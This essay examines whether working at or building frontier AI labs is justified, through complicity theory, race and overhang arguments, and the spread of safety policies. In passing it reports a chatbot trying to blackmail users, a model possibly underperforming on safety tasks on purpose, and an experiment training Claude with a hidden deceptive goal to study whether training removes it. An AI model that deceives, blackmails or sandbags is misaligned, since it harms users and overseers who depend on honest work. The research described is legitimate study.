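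Replaceability seems to be a better excuse for an employee than for a company, because if one person turns down a job like George's, someone else will often take it. William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that people choosing a career should compare what they would do in a job with what the next applicant would do. A banker who gives away much of a large salary may do more good than a charity worker, since the next banker would probably have kept the money, while the next charity worker would have done similar work. The harm a banker does also looks smaller if the next one would have done it too.

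MacAskill later became more cautious. In an article for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he and Benjamin Todd advised that taking a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good is almost always a mistake. People misjudge the benefits, and ordinary moral rules exist partly to guard against such misjudgements. Someone who turns down a job is also rarely replaced perfectly. If a lab would hire both that person and the next applicant, accepting the job makes the lab bigger.

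In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the humanitarian doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin give a more detailed account of an employee's position. They distinguish people who commit a wrong together from people who are complicit, who knowingly contribute to a wrong somebody else commits. A lab that trains a catastrophic model has done the main wrong itself. Many of its employees are closer to complicity, and so is a lab whose releases merely spur a rival to do something reckless.

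Complicity comes in degrees, which Lepora and Goodin set out in a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is how responsible people are for contributing, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much they contributed, and *S* is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. An act can contribute even if the wrong would have gone ahead without it, so replaceability doesn't reduce *C* to zero. *C* also depends on how central the contribution was, how close it came to the wrong itself and whether anyone could undo it.

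Nobody can measure the quantities in this formula, and if *B* is human extinction, then under the formula even the company's cook is seriously to blame. The formula works better as a list of questions. Those questions distinguish staff who give a model its abilities from staff who look for its faults, even if both work in the same building and hold the same beliefs about the risk.

Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. The food kept innocent people alive, but it also helped the killers regroup. Some agencies left. Those that stayed could reasonably think they were doing right while admitting that their aid helped the killers.

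### Joe Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Carlsmith made a similar admission when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet.

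He tentatively thought that Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most capable models, publish demonstrations of frightening behaviour and support regulation with unusual credibility. But he was wary of any argument that relies on the company doing such things when that would cripple its business.

More unusually, he argued that whether Anthropic is good for the world is "not a decisive crux" for working there, provided that his own work would do good. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and he believed they were right to work there.

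Carlsmith reasons in a footnote that, as a first approximation, new employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing, so they should expect to do harm at a harmful one. But one person's work can have the opposite effect, as when someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model at a company that should never have trained it. Carlsmith says people have to judge this case by case and allow for their own biases.

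He treats whether such work is permissible as a further question. Even if working at a harmful institution has good results, it may break a moral rule, or be a policy that people in the same position should not all adopt. He doesn't try to settle this, but relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including the Anthropic researchers Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work on safety there. He concludes only that "Anthropic is net negative, and one shouldn't work at institutions like that" is not a sufficient argument.

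That conclusion is sound, since the effects of a part can differ from the effects of the whole. But it only removes one objection to taking the job. It doesn't show that the job is permissible, and an intuition about people one admires is weak evidence that it is. The argument also supports some employees much better than others. Carlsmith went to work on how Claude should behave. An engineer who makes the next model more capable can't claim to be working against the company's main direction, and would need to believe that the company itself does more good than harm. Carlsmith also rejects the lazy use of replaceability, in which people say that others will build AI anyway when they really want "to be part of the action".

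One commenter thought the essay read like a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of campaigning for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. Carlsmith did say that he might do more valuable work elsewhere and that much of his uncertainty was about this, but he chose not to explain his thinking. The essay therefore leaves out the comparison that matters most in the case of the trapped miners.

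### Jacob Coxon leaves

Coxon, a mathematician, worked on pretraining, the early stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague as saying that Coxon was "building the brain" and that somebody else trained it how to behave. A friend had urged him to give up pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but at the time he assumed that governments would slow AI down if they needed to.

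Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he left, but the change did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom". He resigned on 8 September, after four months at the company and before any of his Anthropic shares had vested.

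In a public statement quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon directly challenged the argument that others would do the same. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He called entering that race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system).

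He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually make people cut corners. Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) reports that he believes the leaders of both companies sincerely want AI to be safe, and that he blames competition. He told *Time* that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

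Coxon gave two reasons for resigning. At first he meant only to leave, because "I can't be part of this anymore". This is George's reason, and it would hold even if his departure changed nothing. He later decided that the resignation itself might be useful, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind.

His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and within days the heads of rival labs agreed that AI development should slow down. It is unclear how much he contributed to that agreement, because the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the industry, and in July more than a thousand lab employees had asked for ways to slow down. Still, he probably had more influence by resigning than he would have had by training models for another four months. Rotblat had no such opportunity, because the authorities forbade him to explain why he left Los Alamos.

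Forlini (2026), in *But he fails to answer the most essential question*, objected that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. That criticism was fairer to Coxon's first post than to his later statements. He told *Time* that the leading companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He has also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

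Coxon and Carlsmith agree about most of the facts. Both think that AI could kill everyone, that private companies should not be taking this risk, and that developers should slow down together. Hubinger, one of the people Carlsmith had said were right to work at Anthropic, stayed there after saying publicly that Coxon was correct about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

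Somebody in Hubinger's position can argue, as the older chemist did to George, that if everyone who worries about AI leaves, people who don't worry will take their places. This is a serious reason for a safety researcher to stay, provided the company acts on their findings. It is a poor reason for somebody who works on pretraining, because their concern for safety may have little effect on how dangerous the finished model is.

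People can also leave without giving up safety work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an outside evaluator.

Coxon asked the researchers who remained whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". The question is stronger when put to all of them together, because a lab can replace one pretraining researcher within weeks but would struggle to replace several hundred who refused to start the next training run until their employers agreed on limits. They may not have this power for long, since AI is already taking over part of their work.

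## Can going faster now leave more time for safety later?

A lab that admits to bringing the danger closer may still have the defence that going faster now leaves more time later, when time is more useful. Grace collected several versions of this argument from people who worried about AI. Some thought that faster work would make progress smoother, and that this mattered more than having longer to prepare. Some thought that speeding up now would force progress to slow down later. Others wanted to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop, because they thought safety research would be most useful at that point.

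In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander worked out three arguments on OpenAI's behalf for using up time now to gain time later, and gave three conditions for the trade to be worthwhile. Using up time now must really produce extra time later, a little time later must be worth a lot of time now, and everyone involved, including companies and governments, must play their part without ruining the plan at the last moment. He doubted that any of these conditions held.

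A rough formula shows how they combine. Suppose a company's push brings the danger forward by *d* months for everybody and gives the company a lead of *L* months. Let *v* be the number of early months that one month near the danger is worth, and *q* the chance that the company really spends its lead on safety. The trade pays if

*v* × *q* × *L* > *d*

Suppose the push takes away six months the world could have used for safety work, the company's lead is three months, and there is an even chance that the company uses that lead well. For the push to be worthwhile, a month of safety work late on must be worth more than four early months. If the lead is only one month, a late month must be worth more than twelve early ones.

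### Build a lead, then spend it

The race argument, as Alexander reconstructed it, goes like this:

1. Alignment researchers learn more from a month with advanced AI than from a month with weak AI.
2. The careful developers are ahead of the careless ones, say by two years.
3. The careful developers can slow down whenever they like until the others catch up, but they can use up their lead only once.
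4. So they should go at full speed now and slow down just before dangerous AI arrives.

Researchers would get two more years whether AI developers slowed down in 2023 or waited another five or ten years to do so, but after the wait they could use that time to study how to stop advanced AI from inventing superweapons, rather than how to stop chatbots from using offensive language.

The argument also depends on what happens when the lead runs out and the careless developers build equally capable systems. The extra research protects people from those systems only if their developers adopt it, or if the leader's AI can somehow defend everyone against them.

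In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is relying on the second possibility. CA23 infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI improve itself much further and gamble on a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a drastic step in which one developer uses very powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. CA23 grants that this is one of very few complete plans for securing humanity's long-term safety, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible, but still considers it deeply flawed.

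Amodei denies that this is the plan. He wants a race to the top, in which a careful developer's practices spread to its rivals, and he writes that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He thinks it works even for a company that isn't in the lead, though less well. Yet he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the race argument applied to countries. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a list of complaints in which the critic Nathan Calvin includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to race, even if its stated strategy is a race to the top.

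Alexander has moved towards the race argument since 2023, at least as a fallback. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's new position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that careful companies should stop and their employees should quit, whatever anyone else does. Alexander still prefers a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He also thinks that in many of the futures that turn out well, careful companies will have stayed in the race and used their position well, so he opposes a campaign that would remove them from it.

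Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He describes the fallback as a plan in which the good companies build very dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, work on making it safe, and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful rivals overtake them. Buterin finds this wiser in tone than the plans of Americans who openly want to dominate the world with AI, but functionally the same, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys conclude that they must build powerful AI first.

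His objection applies to the second premise. Alexander had already noted in 2023 that people who make the race argument usually mean themselves when they talk about the good people. If two labs each believe this, each will speed up to stay ahead of the other. Both then bring the danger closer, and at most one gets a lead.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who started the OpenAI team that applied human feedback to language models, suggests another use for a lead. A lab would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not pause too. It would lose part of its lead but learn whether its rivals were unwilling to stop, as the race argument assumes.

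### How long the leads are

In 2023, Alexander argued from past examples that leads in AI did not last. DeepMind had expected to stay ahead, but OpenAI caught up. Within a few months of OpenAI releasing its GPT models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. After OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E, small start-ups took only a few months to produce Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Alexander concluded that the research had moved everyone forward together and used up time without any benefit.

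Karen Hao's account of how slowly Google and the investors reacted to GPT-3 suggests that one of these leads lasted about two years, longer than he thought. But OpenAI then released the product that set off the race, so the example supports Alexander's first condition while counting against his third.

The leads estimated in 2026 are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month available when it reaches the most capable AI it can control. The table compares these leads with the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, taking "a few months" to mean three.

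| Lead | Estimated length | Share of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over its nearest rival, when it would want to pause (CA23) | Under 1 month | Under 4% to 8% |
| One American frontier lab over another (Amodei) | Rarely more than a few months | About 13% to 25% |
| American labs over Chinese models (Amodei) | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | 25% to 100% |

Only the American labs' lead over China comes close to providing more time for safety later, and no single company can use that lead alone. If Anthropic stopped for a year, OpenAI would overtake it within months and the danger would arrive at about the same time. The American labs would have to stop together. Amodei seems to accept this, since he expects the extra year or two to come from coordination between companies and governments and doesn't claim that Anthropic could provide it alone.

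These figures are the judgements of a chief executive and one of his critics, and they don't fully agree. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Several months is much more than CA23 allows. But CA23 predicts Anthropic's lead at a later and more dangerous stage, and a lead can shrink before then even if the leader does nothing wrong. A rival that is four months behind will catch up with the leader's present model in two months if its research becomes twice as fast. The lead could also grow, if the leader's AI speeds up its research more than the rival's AI does.

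The race argument must also include a point at which labs stop racing. In 2023 the danger seemed far enough away for labs to save their lead for later. By November 2026, according to *AI #194*, another issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario had AI rapidly improving itself in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks many people have shortened their forecasts too much. But if Christiano is even roughly right, the time to use that lead has come, and a careful lab that went at full speed in 2023 should, on the same premises, now slow down.

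### Using up the overhang

In his second argument, which concerns computing power, Alexander supposes that people could cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but not one with an IQ of 1,000. Researchers would therefore want as much time as possible between the two, partly because AI at the lower level might still be mostly on their side and could help with alignment.

How much time people have between the lower and higher levels of AI depends on what drives progress. Computing power grows slowly and visibly, because giant computers are expensive and somebody would notice if a terrorist or a rogue AI ordered one. Better algorithms can arrive much faster. An AI at the lower level might find all the easy improvements that people had missed and reach the higher level before anyone noticed. If people find those improvements first, later progress has to wait for new computers. On this argument, labs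 should do a lot of research now.

A made-up example shows how going faster now could leave more time later. It measures AI progress in doublings of computing power and counts better algorithms as extra doublings. Hardware doubles twice a year, and better algorithms can add 8 doublings in total. AI is very capable but manageable after 20 doublings, and unmanageable after 30. If nobody looks for better algorithms, hardware alone produces manageable AI in year 10. That AI quickly finds the algorithms, and hardware supplies the last two doublings within a year. If people find the algorithms by year 6, manageable AI arrives then, and the remaining ten doublings must all come from hardware, which takes five years.

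| | Manageable AI arrives | Unmanageable AI arrives | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for better algorithms early | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year |
| People find them by year 6 | Year 6 | Year 11 | 5 years |
| People find them by year 6, and hardware then grows 50% faster | Year 6 | Year 9, month 4 | 3 years 4 months |

The argument works in the second row, where researchers get five years with manageable AI instead of one and the danger arrives no sooner. In the third row, better AI attracts investors, who pay for more computers. Researchers still get more than three times as long with manageable AI, but the danger comes 20 months earlier. If hardware grew five times as fast, they would get no extra time with manageable AI and would lose four years overall.

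When Alexander wrote, he imagined a company that had spent $100 million on computers and would need a while to raise $1 billion for the next ones. By late 2026 Anthropic alone had deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to Calvin's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The sums aren't directly comparable, since the deals presumably cover many machines over several years, but acquiring hardware is no longer the slow step that the argument needs. It may not be conspicuous either, because the swarm Amodei fears would take over other people's computers instead of buying chips.

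The argument also assumes that human researchers can find most of the improvements before AI does. Improvements that only a very capable AI could find will still be there when it arrives, however hard people work now. But people don't always exploit an overhang as soon as they can. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. It would be unwise to expect AI systems to be as slow when their job is to look for improvements.

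### Waiting for a scare

The fire-alarm argument is the most hopeful of Alexander's three. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail its users, and people laughed it off. In his scenario, a stronger AI eventually does something really frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. Everyone then agrees that AI is dangerous, brilliant people move into alignment research, and the labs might agree to a truce. These responses would take time, so it would be better for the scare to come five years before AI can build superweapons than five months before. Going faster now might lengthen the time between the two.

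The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild version of the scare Alexander imagined, and it killed nobody. The response he imagined also partly happened. The labs made appeals in September and agreed to a voluntary accord, but no law followed.

The claim about the interval has held up much less well. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be 8 to 14 months after the attack, much closer to Alexander's five months than to his five years. Amodei may be wrong, and even such a takeover would fall far short of superweapons. But there is no obvious reason for speed to lengthen the interval. Speed brings both the scare and the danger forward, and once AI helps with research, the steps between them also take less time.

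People can also become alarmed about AI without anyone being harmed. *AI #194* describes how many people changed their forecasts sharply after METR reported on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. A careful measurement at one company, rather than an attack, had alarmed experts. Labs can give more warnings of this kind by testing and publishing more, without building stronger models any sooner.

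One 2023 defence of acceleration compares AI development to swinging a heavy pendulum and argues for seeking out scares. Its author wanted OpenAI to offer versions of its products without the safety training, so that the public could see how badly a powerful AI might behave. The author thought Bing had been a good lesson, but Microsoft could quietly modify it. The author starts from a fair point, that holding back isn't automatically safe. Prohibition in the United States, for example, was meant to reduce harm but led to a large increase in organised crime. The author judges each step towards the danger by how much it makes society adapt.

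The pendulum game is hard because the losing button is slightly lower than the winning one, and a pendulum that swings freely rises about equally high on both sides. A swing big enough to reach the winning button would already have hit the losing one. The player has to let the pendulum rise to just below the losing button, then add the missing height with one last push in the other direction. So the player needs to see the losing button in time and also have some strength in reserve, much as the race argument requires a lead that nobody has used up.

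The case for seeking out scares was also stronger when they were rare. In 2026 the labs produced several without trying.

### Time to get used to it

OpenAI argued in 2023 that people, governments and companies adapt to a technology by using it, and that they cope better with several small changes than with one large one. It concluded that a lab should release each stronger system as it is developed, while the stakes are low, rather than hold everything back until the end.

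Alexander replied that this argument doesn't support going at full speed. Somebody who really believed it would release one system, then wait to release the next until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from the first. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch Bing in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. OpenAI's approach was gradual only compared with working in secret and then releasing everything at once, and there are many better plans than either.

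The releases have not slowed since. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on 9 November. Few institutions can change a rule in that time, let alone see whether it works.

Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This resembles Alexander's waiting period, but it would end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone had learned enough by then. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself too quickly inside the labs, so it would give the public extra time only indirectly.

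Developments inside the labs are a growing problem for the adaptation argument, which depends on the public being able to see roughly what the developers have. While Anthropic held Mythos back, people outside had little chance to get used to it. Holding back a dangerous model may well be right, but a lab can't do that and also claim to be giving society practice with its most advanced work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI development tasks, and customers don't learn about that work by using Claude to write letters.

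When OpenAI's chief executive circulated a draft of the 2023 statement, one alignment researcher told him that he expected a sharp change later and that gradual releases would not smooth it out. If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, a few years of experience with chatbots may be poor preparation. The adaptation argument still makes sense for fraud, schoolwork and jobs, where people have already changed their habits, but it is now much weaker for the systems that worry the labs themselves.

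### Better models for safety researchers

The remaining argument, which safety researchers inside the labs have the most reason to believe, is that stronger models make for better safety research. For example, researchers can't study deception in a model that is too weak to deceive. A lab that wants to do the best safety research therefore has to build stronger models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic took this view in 2023, and describes one of the experiments that were supposed to justify it.

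Evan Hubinger's team planned a version of Claude that would openly try to be helpful and harmless while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to test whether RLHF, the standard training on people's ratings, would remove the secret goal. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned Hubinger not to assume that the goal would survive, since simple deception is inefficient and might disappear in training. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that if the goal did disappear, the team might simply not have tried hard enough to produce a deceptive model.

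The experiment supports the argument, because a stronger model could have produced more convincing deception. But it also undermines Amodei's claim that the models of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to have been useful, since his own company was training a model to deceive at the time in order to study deception. The researchers Alexander spoke to said they already had plenty of work, and would have preferred to understand the existing models before the next ones came out.

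The premise about stronger models has become much more convincing since then. Amodei calls today's systems "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong with it. But if researchers can still learn so much from these systems, they don't need stronger ones yet, and Amodei draws the same conclusion when he asks for slower progress. The argument may justify having built the current models, but it gives little reason to hurry towards the next ones.

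Amodei wants each frontier lab to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access that its employees have. Where that happens, some safety researchers can study the strongest models without working for a company that builds them or adding another competitor to the race.

In a more ambitious version of this argument, AI does the safety research itself. That would be a strong reason to build more capable models, because each one would directly speed up work on protection. But the argument holds only if AI speeds up safety research at least as much as capabilities research. Suppose both kinds of work would have taken another 12 months, and AI then makes capabilities research twice as fast but safety research only one and a half times as fast. The dangerous system arrives after 6 months and the protection after 8, so the protection is two months late instead of on time.

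Early evidence points that way. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, while *AI #194* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, underperforms on safety research tasks. One model's results aren't conclusive, and the next model may do better. But poor results on safety work are worrying whether the model lacks the skill or isn't really trying.

A lab can respond by giving its safety researchers the first use of each new model. Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future ones more capable, but its alignment and security staff may use it straight away. This is a fairly pure form of differential acceleration, but *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety.

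## Does a careful developer make its rivals more careful?

The arguments for saving up time mostly require a lab to get ahead of its rivals and stay there. Amodei's race to the top requires only that a careful company be successful enough for rivals, customers and lawmakers to notice what it does. Its practices may then spread to developers who would not have adopted them on their own. If so, the company's safeguards would also protect people from other developers' models, which could make up for a good deal of acceleration. But a careful company is also one more competitor, which gives the others a reason to hurry.

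### Anthropic's bet

The shortest statement of the case is in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but builds it as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. Selling Claude is part of the plan because the revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms. Anthropic also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

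Anthropic's earlier *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the trade-off this creates. The company said it had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying only systems far behind the frontier. At the time, it generally didn't publish its capabilities work, and it had begun releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

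When it revised its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) described a race to the top as one in which companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic hoped that other developers would publish similar policies, and that these would become voluntary standards or the basis for laws.

A rival could have selfish reasons to adopt a careful developer's safeguards. Business customers may ask why it lacks a safeguard that Claude has, researchers may prefer to work for the more careful company, and a regulator may treat the best practice in the industry as the minimum. Much of the idea's appeal is that these pressures can work even if the rival doesn't worry about catastrophe. But outsiders must be able to see the safeguard, and the rival must be able to copy it at fairly low cost.

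### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, shows how competition could instead make developers less careful. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

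A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, the most skilful team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, and when µ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

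Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same *s*. One team now considers reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *s* × *e* × ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

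*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows their results for a fierce race (µ = 1, *e* = 1) and a milder one in which capability matters more (µ = 5, *e* = 0.5).

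| What each team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, except in the milder race where teams know only their own capability. In that race, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

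Knowledge also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where nobody knows anything, since people knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now compare test scores with every release, so the bottom row probably describes them better.

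All the teams in the model are alike, so representing a careful newcomer takes a small extension. In the fierce race between two teams who know nobody's capability, the risk is 50%. If a third team joins and never cuts corners, it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two have less chance of winning, so they have less to lose by gambling and take slightly fewer precautions. The total risk stays at almost exactly 50%. If the newcomer instead competes on the same terms as the others, the risk rises to 67%. To bring it back to 50%, the newcomer would have to reduce the enmity among all three teams from 1 to two-thirds.

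This result is bleak for a company with Anthropic's strategy, but it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A safeguard that takes almost no time doesn't lower a team's score, and a law that binds every team doesn't change who wins. The model leaves out laws, and its teams can't learn safety methods from each other. The race to the top is therefore best understood as a claim that what the model leaves out matters more than the effect of adding a competitor.

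The paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and encouraging teams to merge. It finds that dividing a team would help only in very specific situations. OpenAI's team split in 2021, when some of its researchers left to found Anthropic.

### What two new labs did to the race

OpenAI's founders reasoned much as Anthropic's did later. In an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to develop it first.

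There is little sign that OpenAI's founding by itself made DeepMind move faster. DeepMind's Go program had beaten a professional player in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, and Google was already funding it. The clear effect came seven years later, when OpenAI, which was founded partly to be more responsible than Google, gave Google a reason to be less cautious by releasing ChatGPT. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had been reluctant to release it, partly because false or offensive answers would have damaged the company's reputation. After ChatGPT came out, Google rushed to release a competitor, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

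Anthropic may have helped start the race to release chatbots before anyone outside the company could use Claude. It kept the first Claude for research, which looks like the restraint it promised. But according to Karen Hao, OpenAI's leaders rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. An Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but did not address this episode. OpenAI also had most of what it needed for ChatGPT by then, so the rumour is unlikely to have brought the release forward by more than several months.

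A commenter on *Anthropic’s Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the AI race, so that its research stayed relevant, but not in the lead, because that would make the race worse. The commenter found this reasonable but doubted that it described what was happening, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that claimed to care most about safety, seemed to be speeding up AI by racing each other. By the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic had plainly stopped trying to stay second.

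Some of this competition would have happened anyway. By 2023 Google, Meta and many start-ups had the people and the money to build chatbots, and Anthropic's founders would probably have worked on AI somewhere. But a race between two well-funded groups that know each other's methods and distrust each other's judgement is close to the fierce race in the model. According to Hao, Amodei regularly said "unlike Sam" and "unlike OpenAI" in company meetings.

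### Who copied the scaling policies

The best evidence for the race to the top is that two rivals published safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out the following May. Anthropic considers both broadly similar to its own policy and counts them among its successes. Even *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review of the policy's 2026 revision, lists OpenAI's and DeepMind's response as good news.

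METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025. Besides those three, they were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The policies have a common outline, in which a company says how it will test its models for severe risks and protect them from theft, what safeguards it will apply on release, and who inside the company is accountable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that many of the companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's. Some have also copied a particular safeguard, software that screens questions and answers for help with biological weapons.

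Anthropic shares the credit with others. METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea before any company had adopted it, and advised Anthropic on its policy. In autumn 2023 the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. Nine of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic published their policies only after Seoul.

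Most of these companies would probably have published something under government pressure even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic seems to have changed the form of what they published. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set levels of risk they would not accept and to plan how to stay below them. Officials could ask for this more easily because a frontier lab had already written such a plan and stayed in business. Without that example, companies might have published vaguer principles, or much the same thing six months later.

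The spread then stopped. METR counted twelve companies in March 2025 and twelve again nine months later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that made the Seoul promise but haven't published a policy, including 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu from China and Mistral from France. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that American labs mention most often, isn't among the twelve either. This is a problem for Anthropic's bet, because the company justifies its place at the frontier by pointing to less careful developers, and its example has had the least effect on some of them.

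Weak practices can also spread. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. But Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own, if the cost is similar. If several labs adopted this promise, the race to the top would become a formal rule, since an improvement at one lab would oblige the others to try to match it. However, the cost condition excludes the most important cases, because companies have most reason to avoid copying safeguards that would seriously slow them down.

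### What Anthropic asked lawmakers for

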